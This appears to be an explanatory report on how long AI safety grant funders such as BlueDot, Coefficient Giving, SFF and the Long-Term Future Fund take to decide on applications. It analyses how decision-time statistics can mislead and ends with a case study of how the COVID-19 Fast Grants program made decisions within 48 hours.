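# Grant decision speed and fast grants for new AI safety projects

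## What happens between an application and the money

AI safety work is research, policy work and training that aim to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced AI systems. Philanthropic grants pay for much of it, and people who want to start a new project often begin by applying for one.

How soon applicants hear back depends heavily on the funder. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants at scale in 2026, offers up to $20,000 through a form that takes about 15 minutes. Its *Rapid Grants* page gives an average wait of five days for a decision. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder in the field, has an open call for projects that train, connect or inform people working on AI risk. According to *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, it expects to make most decisions within three months if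 applicants answer follow-up questions promptly. Some of the gap is due to the size of the decisions, since Coefficient's call also covers multi-year grants for whole organizations, but a founder who wants $15,000 to run a workshop could apply to either funder.

### Why waiting costs a new project more

A new AI safety project is often one to three people with a plan but no legal entity, track record or reserves. An established organization that waits four months for a renewal keeps paying salaries from savings or other grants. The founders of a new project have to support themselves during those months, or they keep their old jobs and don't start.

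EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants from them, based its case for its newest fund on this problem. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (August 2026) says founders face a choice between months of uncertain fundraising and a safe job, and warns that people who can't get money in time may do a PhD or take secure work with less impact. A first $25,000 also often determines whether a pilot runs at all. The announcement is a pitch to donors and gives no figure for how many founders were lost to slow decisions, but it is plausible that delays drive some away.

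Review also tends to take longest for new applicants, who often have the least money in reserve. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, its staff sometimes skip a stage when they renew a grant of similar size, and renewals can go faster than first investigations.

Some people don't see a long wait as a failure. An academic commenting on *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, a 2024 forum post by an unhappy applicant, pointed out that grant-funded projects at universities commonly start six months or more after the money is secure. The academic advised applicants to propose a start date of "X months after confirmation". This is sensible advice for anyone with other commitments to wind down, though it works best for people who draw a salary in the meantime.

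### Who the funders are and how they decide

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated on November 1, 2026, profiles thirteen funders, of which Coefficient is by far the largest. A founder without introductions can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund, the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, or the Transformative AI Fund. SFF directs money from Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, and Lightcone Commons is a new platform that works similarly. Manifund is a website where proposals are public. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in August 2026. Schmidt Sciences funds academic research through calls with deadlines. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, Astralis and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had no open application when Manifund compiled the list.

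These funders reach decisions in roughly four ways. Coefficient uses staff-led review, in which employees investigate a proposal and senior colleagues approve it. In a grant round, the funder collects applications up to a deadline and several evaluators judge them together. SFF runs its rounds using the S-Process, which combines the evaluators' judgments of how much each additional dollar to an applicant is worth. Lightcone Commons uses a closely related method.

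In a rolling open call with quick triage, people can apply at any time and staff sort applications as they arrive, as with BlueDot's Rapid Grants. Rolling applications don't guarantee quick decisions, because a funder can accept applications all year and still decide them in rounds. In other cases, a single person with a budget decides. Manifund calls these people regrantors, and *Why self-fund your regranting* describes donors giving budgets to people with expertise, good track records and wide networks. SFF's version is the Speculation Grant, which one person approves before a round and SFF later counts against whatever the round recommends.

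### The stages of a grant

A project goes through seven stages to get a grant: writing the application, screening, evaluation, decision, due diligence, contract and payment. Programs merge or reorder some of them.

The time an applicant must spend varies widely. BlueDot's application takes 15 minutes, while Coefficient Giving estimates that a typical investigation takes around 20 hours of the applicant's time. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) began with a 300-word expression of interest, so applicants with little chance of funding didn't have to write a full proposal. SFF warns that getting money faster requires more information, because anyone who wants a Speculation Grant must also submit the full application for the later round.

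The expensive mistake at this stage is missing a deadline. When Oliver Habryka launched his platform in July 2026, Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* set out rounds every three months, with applications due two months before the recommendations. Under that plan an application on August 22 would get its answer in about 61 days, and one on August 23 in about 152. (The platform has since moved toward more frequent rounds.)

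The next step is screening, in which somebody checks that the proposal is in scope and worth an evaluator's time. Lightcone Commons has a team that reads and tags every application on arrival. At Coefficient, an investigator usually talks to the candidate and then sends a short write-up to senior colleagues, so that nobody requests detailed information for a grant that is unlikely to be approved. Screening stalls when there are too many applications, and it removes less work than one might hope. The organizers of grantmaking.ai, a $1 million round that Manifund housed in 2026, screened out 143 of 581 applications, leaving 438 in contention for 33 grants. A manager at EA Funds reported in the 2024 thread that fewer than a tenth of the LTFF's recent applications were obvious rejections.

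Evaluation usually takes the longest. An evaluator reads the proposal closely, asks questions, checks references and forms a view on the people and the budget. Coefficient Giving says this takes one to three months in a typical case and four to six for complex or multi-year ones. BlueDot's process is lighter. According to *We've given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants*, written when the grant ceiling was $10,000, the team planned to consider calls only for requests above $5,000.

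The LTFF is the best-documented case of evaluation breaking down. Its outgoing chair wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that applications had risen from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, while the fund's managers worked on it three to ten hours a week around their main jobs. She thought moving from three rounds a year to rolling applications brought in grants the fund would otherwise have missed, but it also replaced a few planned busy periods with a constant stream of deadlines. Applicants cause delays too. The EA Funds manager described grantees who took many weeks to answer short questions; one applicant replied, in effect, that the fund had asked for information already in the application. Slow replies and redundant questions are probably both common.

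Senior staff at Coefficient usually make the final decision within one or two weeks and need nothing more from the applicant. In 2024, EA Funds described a longer process in which other managers voted after the evaluator finished, the chair and then outside advisers reviewed the case, and the chair sent the decision. A proposal can wait at each handover. The LTFF's chair called herself a bottleneck because most applications had only one evaluator and she had to review them too. On Lightcone Commons, every participating funder must approve the final allocation, and if one makes a change, all the others can make changes too. A funder can also pause grantmaking entirely, as EA Funds did for two months in 2025 (*EA Funds’ Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July*).

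After a grant is approved, lawyers and operations staff carry out due diligence, checking identity, legal status, conflicts of interest and intended use of the money. They often work at a different organization from the one that made the decision. Coefficient recommends most of its grants to outside partners, who run their own legal review; more than 99.5% of the grants it has conditionally approved have been funded. New projects are less likely than most to be simple cases. *Closing the LTFF* (August 2026) reports that many of the LTFF's more unusual grants, such as those to individuals, for-profits and policy-adjacent work, took disproportionate time and created disproportionate legal risk.

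The 2024 dispute, over an application to offer mental health support, shows how badly this process can go. The evaluator reached a recommendation on November 30. At the end of January the fund rejected the original proposal, because its manager did not believe it could show a clear public benefit, and began looking for a version that lawyers would accept. The legal question was still open in March, and the applicant had meanwhile stopped taking clients. The manager disputed parts of the applicant's account and said the fund had never promised a date, but conceded that a plain refusal would have been better.

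The funder's operations team drafts the contract, which sets the amount, the purpose and any reporting duties, and the recipient signs it. A team without a legal entity has to decide whether a founder will sign as an individual or a fiscal sponsor will sign instead. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives and manages the money for the project. Changes to the plan since the application can reopen the discussion. BlueDot, for example, requires written approval for material changes.

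Payment can add weeks to the process. BlueDot's grantees submit a claim and get a lump sum after any required checks. An older guide, *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, says transfers usually went out once a month, so a grantee who just missed one could wait most of another month unless they asked for an exception. On Lightcone Commons, the money may come from several donors, who have two months to send it once they commit. By contrast, *Manifund 2025 Regrants* says transfers will be made within days of a regrantor's recommendation.

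### Three clocks

There are at least three ways to measure how long a grant takes. Decision time is the number of days from a complete application to a yes or no. Time to money is the number of days from a complete application until the funds are in the grantee's account. Overdue time is the number of days a decision arrives after the date the funder gave.

In a hypothetical case, a project submits a complete application on March 1 to a funder that has promised an answer by March 31. The funder approves the grant on April 10, and the money arrives on May 8. Decision time is 40 days, overdue time is 10 days, and time to money is 68 days, which matters most to a founder who has to pay rent.

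It can be unclear when the wait for a decision starts. A funder that keeps asking questions can argue that the application wasn't complete until the last answer arrived, and the reported time for a two-step call can exclude the wait after the first step. When a funder approaches the grantee, as Coefficient does for most of its grants, there may be no application date.

Overdue time can only be measured against a promised date, and many funders avoid giving one. SFF sets no fixed timeframe for Speculation Grants. EA Funds rewrote its forms in 2023 so that they contained only predictions and aspirations about timing. Yet overdue time may be the delay that angers applicants most. One grantee in the 2024 thread thought a few months was a reasonable wait and objected only because the form had suggested a much shorter one. Another commenter doubled every estimate from organizations in that community,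 treated the result as the minimum, and was often still disappointed.

Funders sometimes notify applicants privately well before they publish a list of awardees, so outsiders can easily misjudge how long a decision took. Schmidt Sciences was due to decide two of its 2026 calls in the summer, and Manifund found no announced awardees by November 1, but applicants may already have been notified.

### What an average leaves out

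Suppose a funder decides ten applications in 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 18, 50 and 120 days. The numbers are invented, but the pattern of many quick decisions and a few very slow ones is realistic.

The ten applicants waited a total of 250 days for an answer, so the mean wait was 25 days. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, was 11 days. The 90th percentile was 50 days, which means nine of the ten applicants had their answer within that time.

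A funder with this record could accurately advertise an average wait of 25 days, though eight of the ten applicants heard sooner and the other two waited at least twice that long. Without the slowest case, the mean falls to 14 days, while the median only moves from 11 to 10. The median is therefore a better estimate of an ordinary wait, but it doesn't show how long a slow decision can take. Someone deciding how many months of savings to set aside needs the 90th percentile, and one applicant in ten waits even longer than that. If a funder promises "most decisions within three months", an applicant can conclude only that the median is under three months.

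Easy refusals also make decisions look faster than they are for serious proposals. If the four fastest decisions were easy refusals, the six applicants with serious proposals waited a median of 16 days and a mean of 37.

The LTFF's chair reported a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023. She also reported a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history, but called that figure very unstable and attributed it to a small number of applications that took very long.

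Recent figures have a different flaw, which is that they leave out cases that are still open. If all ten invented applicants had applied on the same day and the funder had counted its finished cases 30 days later, it would have reported a mean of 10 days, because the two slow cases would still have been open. In the 2024 thread, the EA Funds manager reported a mean of 14 days for applications from the previous 30 days and 25 days for those from the previous 90. A commenter objected that the shorter window could not contain any wait of over a month. The manager had compared open and closed cases and found differences of 0 to 10 days, which is large relative to a mean of 25. Another reader noticed that the fund counted a withdrawal as a decision, so an applicant who gave up in frustration could lower the average. The manager thought slow processing explained at most 5% of withdrawals.

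The first commenter also said funders should publish figures only for applications at least three months old, including the share still without an answer and the 20th, 50th, 80th and 95th percentiles, and should state whether instant refusals count. The manager liked the idea of putting statistics on the site but would not commit to it, because keeping them up to date can be costly.

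## How long AI safety funders take

No AI safety funder seems to publish percentiles of that kind. BlueDot posts running averages, several other funders state a target, and for the rest an outsider has to calculate the time between published dates. The table lists these figures as of November and early December 2026, roughly from the shortest stated time to the longest.

BlueDot runs four of the programs. Besides Rapid Grants, BlueDot's *Grants* lists Seed Grants, which pay for the first 6 to 12 months of a new project or organization, and Media Grants for journalists and other creators. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* describes funding for people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. The Falcon Fund is a $500,000 fund on Manifund, led by the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch. In September, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organizations.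 The Foresight Institute funds AI projects, preferably by people who will work at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. The times for the Falcon Fund, GTR, Foresight and the Transformative AI Fund come from Manifund's bulletin of November 1 and may have changed since.

| Program | Grant size | Stated decision time | Observed time | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | up to $20k | about 5 days | the stated time is itself a running average | yes |
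| Falcon Fund | mostly $25k–$150k | about a week (aim) | none published | yes |
| SFF Speculation Grants | no stated maximum; one person's budget is typically $400k | a week at best, no fixed limit | none published | yes |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20k–$200k | about 2 weeks | 12 days on average (November 1) | yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not published | first response within 21 days (target) | none published | yes |
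| BlueDot Seed and Media Grants | $20k–$200k | about 4 weeks | none published | yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | typically $10k–$150k | 6–8 weeks, with a warning of delays | none published | yes |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | not published | 61 days from the deadline (planned date) | at most 70 days for one grantee | closed August 23; later rounds open |
| Coefficient Giving, open calls | varies widely | most within 3 months (expectation) | none published | yes |
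| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | $200k to over $200M | none listed | none published | yes |
| Foresight Institute | typically $30k–$100k | about 3 months from the deadline | still pending | closed October 31 |
| Schmidt Sciences, Trustworthy AI | up to $5M | "Summer 2026" | no awardees announced after 168 days | closed May 17 |
| SFF 2026 Main Round | about $550k on average | none listed | 161 days from deadline to publication | closed April 22 |

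### What the numbers measure

BlueDot's averages come from real applications, but the five-day average for Rapid Grants covers no stated period, so it changes as new decisions come in. BlueDot had awarded $4.3 million across 1,362 Rapid Grants, or about $3,200 each, so the five-day figure mostly reflects requests far below the $20,000 ceiling. A founder who asks for the full amount may wait longer. The four-week figure for Seed and Media Grants is probably closer to an estimate, since BlueDot had made only 19 Seed Grants and 11 Media Grants.

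GTR's 21 days is a target for the first response, which can be a decision or an invitation to a call. Before it became Coefficient, Open Philanthropy aimed to answer short expressions of interest within three weeks in its *Request for proposals* on AI governance, but applicants who passed that step still faced a full application review. A target like this is the time to a final decision only for applicants who get an early refusal.

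Speculation Grants vary the most in how long they take. According to SFF, a grant can come a week after the request, but the person with the budget may wait until 14 days after the next round's deadline to see who else has applied, and logistical problems can delay the grant further. For the 2026 Main Round, 14 days after the deadline was May 6. Under those rules, a request sent on February 1 could have led to a grant after 7 days or after 94.

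For a grant round, outsiders can usually see only the time between the application deadline and the published recommendations. SFF's 2026 Main Round closed on April 22, and its recommendations appeared 161 days later, on September 30. Some applicants may have heard privately sooner, and those who applied well before the deadline may have waited longer. The round ran late after trouble with its process, but SFF has had long waits before. One applicant to an earlier round reported waiting about five months for a decision on a grant that came to $90,000, and remembered two to three months as normal in previous years. The 2026 recommendations also changed after publication, and by mid-October the total had fallen from $64.58 million to $63.13 million and SFF had publicly withdrawn one recommendation.

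Lightcone Commons came much closer to its plan. Its first round closed on August 23, with recommendations due around October 23. On November 1 the forecasting company Manifold Markets announced that the platform's funders had granted it $275,000, so at least one grantee had an answer within 70 days of the deadline. Manifund found no published results that day, but Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* now links to a report on what the first round funded. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* doesn't state a decision time. The platform planned to close its second round in mid-December, with a cutoff three weeks earlier. Habryka hopes to run monthly rounds in early 2027 and cut the average decision time to two or three weeks, which would make a panel of evaluators about as fast as BlueDot's Career Transition Grants.

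Schmidt Sciences promised applicants to its Trustworthy AI call a decision in "Summer 2026", which is 35 to 128 days after the May 17 deadline. The 168 days in the table run to November 1, and Schmidt doesn't seem to have announced awardees yet. But Schmidt is slow to publish. For an earlier group of 21 awards, Manifund could only work out the timing from news posts by two of the winning universities. Foresight's three months run from October 31, so its applicants should hear around the end of January 2027.

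The three-month estimate on Coefficient's open calls is probably too pessimistic for small requests. When someone complained about the wait for a small project, a member of one of Coefficient's grantmaking teams guessed that the decision would have taken significantly less time, especially if the applicant had flagged a deadline. The same person found three months easier to defend for requests above $500,000, but still wished for faster answers.

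Manifund lists no decision time for Project Tailwind. There is no deadline, and Coefficient may stop taking submissions if too many arrive. Project Tailwind's smallest tier, $200,000 to $2 million, would cover a new organization of ordinary size, but the founder would have no decision time to plan around.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund missed its own deadlines

Outsiders can't compare most of these funders' stated decision times with how long applicants actually waited. The Long-Term Future Fund is a partial exception, because its managers published figures and then argued about them in public with people who had waited.

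In 2023 the LTFF's website promised a response "within eight weeks, and typically in just four weeks". The median response time given earlier, 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023, comes from the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). It closely matches the typical four weeks, but a median doesn't show whether every applicant heard within eight.

Applicants who got a full evaluation may have waited longer than the median suggests. According to the same report, the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50% excluding desk rejections (refusals without a full evaluation), so about a quarter of all decisions were desk rejections. If the median covers desk rejections and nearly all of them arrived within 29 days, which seems likely but isn't stated in the report, then only about a third of the applicants who got a full evaluation heard back within 29 days.

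Bergal and colleagues counted an average of 35 applications a month to the LTFF in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Meanwhile, funding for the field fell at the end of 2022, around the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the LTFF raised its bar for grants. By the summer of 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve, about one month's grants. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the proposals that had cleared the bar until it could raise more money.

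The argument began in September 2023, when a critic pointed out that the fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, although its managers had acknowledged an average of around two months, which presumably included many easy decisions. The fund warned applicants that it might miss their deadlines, but not that it might also miss its own. According to the critic, applicants whose date had passed could send several emails and wait weeks more to learn what was going on. The critic wanted the site to show when applicants usually heard back, and the fund to send a new estimate whenever it missed a date.

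The managers disagreed about how much of the criticism to accept. One called it "very fair" and apologized, saying they had thought the eight-week promise was already gone from the site. This manager suggested that donors who cared about speed look at Manifund. A colleague thought "very fair" went too far. Over the period covered by the 29-day median, a mostly part-time team had evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended over 300 grants, and the colleague had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, SFF and Longview. Both agreed that applicants deserved more accurate expectations, but that providing them would have raised the fund's impact by no more than 10%.

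Someone with long experience of nonprofit fundraising defended the LTFF, guessing that 80% of institutional funders take longer than two months to answer and that the usual wait is three to six months. The critic replied that the LTFF was failing to meet a standard it had set for itself. That seems right, because knowing that other foundations take six months does little to help an applicant who has planned around eight weeks.

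One manager blamed the delays on a fivefold rise in volume over one to two years. The published monthly counts show a rise of about 2.6-fold, and the chair's annual totals show a little over fourfold. The critic replied that a surge lasting so long was no longer temporary, and suggested automatic deadline reminders. The fund already had these, so the staff knew when deadlines were approaching and still missed them. One of them explained that this was partly because the shortage of money had led them to put fundraising and public communication ahead of quick replies. A participant also suspected that once a team has missed one deadline, it finds the next one easier to ignore. The managers planned to clear the backlog and then make named people responsible for deadlines. They ranked this among their top four priorities, though not first.

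The LTFF later tried a fixed decision date. In *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, it set an application deadline of February 15 and promised decisions by March 31, 44 days later. It then paused grantmaking in June and July 2025. According to *EA Funds grantmaking pause*, any application not evaluated by June 1 would wait until August 1. The LTFF was already making fewer grants by then. The public database lists 100 to 200 LTFF grants a year through 2024, 20 in 2025 and 13 in 2026.

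The managers closed the LTFF in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* cites legal friction, other work the managers found more valuable, and the arrival of other funders with high-volume programs, but doesn't list slow responses as a reason. The LTFF passed pending applications to Lightcone Commons for its first round if the applicants had agreed to share them, and promised everyone still waiting an answer either way.

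The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, was at first more careful about promising response times. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new team refused to give response times "before we can stand behind them", warned of slow answers in the first months and promised metrics in a quarterly report before the end of 2026. But by November 1 the fund had a stated response time of six to eight weeks, and its application form warned that responses were taking longer than usual. The LTFF also used to promise a response within eight weeks. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* advertises fast funding from a full-time team, whereas the previous managers worked a few hours a week. There is no public record yet of whether this change has helped.

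### Whether certainty matters more than speed

JJ Hepburn's organization, AI Safety Support, had received grants from both the LTFF and SFF, but it ran out of money while waiting for another grant decision. By then Hepburn had decided that even an approval would not keep the project going beyond that grant. A core reason for closing it was that Hepburn did not want to apply for grants again.

Hepburn argued from this experience that certainty matters more than speed. On this view, someone who expects a decision in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than someone who expects it in 90 and gets it in 85. The person told 90 days can take contract work, keep a lease or tell a collaborator when to expect news. The person told 30 spends five days wondering whether to send a reminder and worrying about annoying whoever controls their salary.

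Hepburn also thought publishing an average makes this worse. If a funder reports a median of N days, an applicant who has heard nothing on day N+5 can't tell whether anything is wrong. Hepburn compared publishing an average to a taxi app that shows the worldwide average wait over the past year but no map of the driver's progress.

The ten invented decisions from the previous section show how misleading a median can be. Their median was 11 days and their mean 25. An applicant who has heard nothing by day 11 is in the slower half, whose decisions took 12, 14, 18, 50 and 120 days. Those average just under 43 days, so this applicant should expect to wait about 32 more, which is longer than the 25 days they should have expected when they applied. After 18 days of silence, the expected further wait is 67 days.

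This is a good argument against publishing only a median, but not against publishing statistics in general. With a 90th or 95th percentile, an applicant can see when silence has become unusual and a reminder is reasonable. Another participant in the same discussion complained that people can't make an informed choice before they apply because funders hide the full spread of their decision times. Hepburn and this commenter both objected to the lack of any information about slow cases.

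Hepburn proposed a hard due date for decisions, which should be "embarrassingly achievable". An ideal fund would collect applications and donations together for 90 days, close both, and decide by a fixed date. It would then know its whole budget and all of its applicants, so it would have no reason to delay a good proposal in case a better one arrived. As an applicant, Hepburn would also set a personal deadline and withdraw the day after it passed.

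One grantmaker objected that many of the most valuable grants need a quick answer, and that some proposals take far longer to evaluate than others. A fixed round delays decisions on easy cases and forces the funder to reject hard ones it might have favored after more evaluation. Hepburn accepted that such a fund couldn't serve urgent applicants, and thought separate programs should serve them.

Hepburn's comparison also leaves out whether applicants can afford to wait the extra 50 days. Someone with a job may well prefer a reliable 85-day wait to an uncertain 35-day one, but a founder with two months of savings would run out of money before the decision came. Many founders of new projects can't afford to wait that long.

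Habryka's team ran Lightspeed Grants in 2023. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, applicants could expect a response within 60 days, or could ask for a faster review by evaluators who could fund them immediately. Hepburn thought the main decisions had taken much longer than expected but praised how they were handled, because applicants had a clear date and good communication. Habryka remembered telling everyone within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant, and finishing the round at the deadline or perhaps a week or two after it.

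The programs in the table do poorly by Hepburn's standard, since none of those open in early December commits to a firm date for a final answer. Lightcone Commons comes closest, with a planned closing date for its round. GTR's date covers only the first response, Coefficient's three months cover only most applicants, and the Transformative AI Fund's estimate of six to eight weeks comes with a warning that makes it nearly meaningless. Speculation Grants would rank near the bottom. Yet Habryka, who helped design the software for them, recommended them in the same discussion as by far the best bet for anyone who needs money quickly. His advice also holds up, because the application counts for the next round too, and leaving it open requires nothing more from the applicant.

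The argument is weaker for the quickest programs. Someone who waits three times BlueDot's average for a Rapid Grant waits 15 days, which would disrupt few plans. Three times six weeks is over four months.

### How far speed follows grant size

Larger grants take longer at the two ends of the table, but size explains much less of the spread in the middle. BlueDot decides in five days on grants that average about $3,200, and SFF took 161 days over a round in which the average recommendation was about $550,000. In the middle, a founder who wants $100,000 for an AI safety project could face a stated wait of one week at the Falcon Fund, two to four weeks at BlueDot, six to eight weeks at the Transformative AI Fund, or about three months from the deadline at Foresight.

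BlueDot's own programs show the same thing on a smaller scale. A Seed Grant takes twice as long as a Career Transition Grant, though both programs make grants of $20,000 to $200,000. Seed Grants have averaged about $79,000 and Career Transition Grants about $63,000. BlueDot probably has more questions about a new organization than about one person's plan for the year. The Seed program is also newer, so the difference in speed may disappear.

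Speculation Grants are the clearest exception. A single person with a budget of around $400,000 can approve a grant within a week, while an applicant to an earlier SFF round waited five months for $90,000. In any round, a person asking for $50,000 waits for the same date as an organization asking for $5 million. The delay seems easier to predict from how many people have to agree and whether they wait for a common date than from the amount.

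Part of the link between grant size and speed also comes from how funders divide up the field. In its AI governance call, Open Philanthropy preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and suggested that smaller projects ideally go to other funders, such as SFF and the LTFF. Funders with long reviews mostly leave small grants to others, so there are few cases of one funder handling both large and small grants in the same way. The LTFF has since closed, so founders who follow that advice have one fewer funder to apply to.

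### Funders with no measurable decision time

These waiting times don't apply to most of the money in the field. Manifund's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion across thirteen funders, with some double counting where one funder pays another. The six that take general applications account for about $142 million, or 8%, and Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself.

The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund together expect to give about $690 million. None of them has an open application, and outsiders can't measure how long any of them takes to decide. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, does accept proposals by email, but it doesn't respond to most of them, so senders have to decide when to assume they've been rejected.

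The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund may be one of the quickest funders. Its stated purpose is to act quickly on time-sensitive gaps, and it has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 with about one full-time employee. The wait for a grant starts when the fund first hears of a project, and the project's team may not know that date.

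## How the COVID-19 Fast Grants program decided in 48 hours

The fastest AI safety program in the table takes about five days to decide on grants that average $3,200. In April 2020, Fast Grants promised scientists an answer within 48 hours on requests of up to $500,000 for COVID-19 research, and its average grant was about $190,000. Foundations and government agencies soon asked its director how they could speed up too. This section explains how the program decided so quickly and how far others can copy it.

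### Ten days from idea to launch

The economist Tyler Cowen, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, started Fast Grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023) traces the program to a five-minute call between Collison and Cowen in March 2020. The United States was going into lockdown, and leading virologists were waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new virus. In an account published by the venture capital firm a16z (2021), the founders wrote that they had expected the government to release research money within days. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, normally takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application.

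Fast Grants opened on April 7, about ten days after the founders had the idea. They could move quickly because they didn't have to create a funder. Cowen already ran a program at George Mason University's Mercatus Center called Emergent Ventures, which was built for quick grants outside medicine. Mercatus was a charity that could take donations and pay grantees from the first day. Cowen had also chaired it for 22 years, and Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* suggests that this helped because he could approve the project himself. Stripe supplied software for assigning reviews and tracking scores. That left the founders to set up a website and a form, assemble a team of reviewers and raise the first donations in those ten days. A group that also needed a legal entity, a bank account and tax-exempt status would have taken much longer.

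According to Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, applicants had to be principal investigators at an academic institution, meaning scientists who run their own lab or research program. They had to be already working on something that could help with the pandemic within six months and need more money to finish it. They could live in any country and ask for $10,000 to $500,000. The founders deliberately excluded scientists who had only an idea for a COVID-19 project. These conditions saved reviewers a lot of work, because they could check most of them in a minute or two and didn't have to assess whether the applicant could run a lab.

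The founders meant the form to take under 30 minutes. Silvana Konermann, the Stanford biochemist who led the reviewers, thought it might take up to an hour (Piper, 2020, *This new charity offers scientists coronavirus grants in 48 hours*, Vox).

Grantees had few duties after receiving the money. They had to send a monthly update for six months, which could be a one-paragraph email, and post their manuscripts publicly when submitting them to a journal. They could change their plans as long as the money still went to COVID-19 research. Fast Grants let universities keep at most 10% of a grant for overhead.

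### Four to eight minutes per application

The founders expected at most a few hundred applications but got 4,000 serious ones in the first week. Over the life of the program they received more than 6,000 applications, raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants, funding about 4% of applicants.

Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers and from leading universities and labs, read the applications. The founders estimate that each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours reviewing. That makes 400 to 800 hours in total, or 4 to 8 minutes per application.

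Accounts differ on how the reviewers divided those minutes. The founders and Piper say at least three reviewers looked at every *funded* application. *COVID 'Fast Grants' sped up pandemic science* (2021), a *Nature* news article, says at least three read *each* application. If that is right, the team did at least 18,000 readings at an average of 80 to 160 seconds, barely enough time to read a page. The founders' version is much more plausible. If a first reader spent three minutes on every application, that would use 300 hours and leave 100 to 500 for second and third readings. If 600 applications got that far, reviewers could have spent another 10 to 50 minutes on each. The three minutes and the 600 are guesses, but they show that reviewers could have given the best candidates a reasonable look despite the tiny average.

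The reviewers also didn't have to agree. The founders looked for projects that at least one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding, and a lukewarm third opinion didn't rule a proposal out. Reviewers made recommendations, and Cowen made the final decision. This saved the time a committee spends settling disagreements, and it probably favored unusual projects over ones that everybody found acceptable. By comparison, a successful NIH application goes through 10 to 20 scientists and program officers in three phases of review.

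The founders acknowledge that they wanted to find promising projects quickly and did not aim for perfection or fairness. They also doubt that more review time would have changed many of their decisions. They may be right, but they report no test of this. A second team could have tested it by spending an hour on each of 100 randomly chosen rejected applications and counting how many it would have funded.

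The low success rate made it easier to choose good projects quickly. Collison told Piper that the median application was very strong. A funder that can pay for only 4% of a strong pool will end up with good projects even if its readers are hasty. Most of its mistakes will be refusals of equally good projects. Fast Grants refused about 22 applicants for each one it funded, and outsiders can't easily see which of those refusals were mistakes.

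Because most applications were refused, the short form may have mattered as much as the quick answer. The 6,000 applicants each spent 30 to 60 minutes on the form, or 3,000 to 6,000 hours in total, several times what the reviewers spent reading the applications. About 96% of the applicants' hours led to no grant. A 20-hour form would have taken them 120,000 hours.

Mercatus kept less than 3% of the money for overhead. Apart from the reviewers, four part-time people ran the program, each spending a few hours a week on it once it was set up. Piper describes the reviewers as volunteers, so the 3% may not include their time. But paying them $100 an hour for 800 hours would have added only $80,000, or 0.16% of $50 million.

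### How long the 48 hours lasted

The first grants took five days, according to Piper, because the reviewers wanted to see how strong the average application was before they chose any. In effect, the program began with a very short grant round, which was sensible because reviewers can't tell whether a proposal belongs in the top 4% before reading a fair number of others.

Within a week the founders had committed all of their first $12 million and closed the application form. Piper counted 67 awards on April 21 and reported that the team was looking for more donations to fund some of the promising projects it had left out. The team evidently raised more, because Inside Philanthropy later counted about $21 million across 127 awards. Fast Grants says it made more than 130 grants in the first call.

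The program's site describes all of those grants as made on the 48-hour cycle, which is hard to reconcile with Piper's count. Unless her figure was out of date, about half of the first call's grantees received approval at least a week after the form closed. Reviewers may well have judged those projects within two days, but the applicants still had to wait until donors sent more money.

The second call opened on July 12 with a promise of decisions within 14 days. By then many of the obvious projects were under way, and the science had advanced enough that proposals often merited a closer look. The founders add that they often had to scrutinize earlier results when considering later grants. They could still approve an urgent project immediately.

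A scientist who was ready to apply just after the first call closed, around April 14, had to wait about 89 days for the second call and then up to 14 more for an answer. The total is more than three months, roughly what Coefficient Giving allows itself for an open call, but none of it counts toward the program's decision time. Still, closing the form was probably kinder than leaving it open, which the LTFF did when it ran short of money in 2023.

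By August 15, 2020, Fast Grants had made 176 awards, and by the end of the year it had made more than 260. A year later it raised nearly $7 million more and sent nearly $4 million to researchers at the University of Washington and Caltech who were working on a vaccine against all coronaviruses, according to George Mason University's *Fast Grants to aid in the development of a pan-coronavirus vaccine* (2021). The founders had earlier listed the Caltech work among their speculative bets, so in at least one case they gave more money to a project they had first chosen quickly.

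### What grantees reported

In 2021 the founders asked grantees what difference the money had made. About 80 answered, a little under a third of all grantees. Of these, 64% said the work would not have happened without a Fast Grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. *Nature* gives the 64% figure as 67%. Both figures may come from the same answers, since leaving out the 4% who chose neither reply would raise 64% to 67%.

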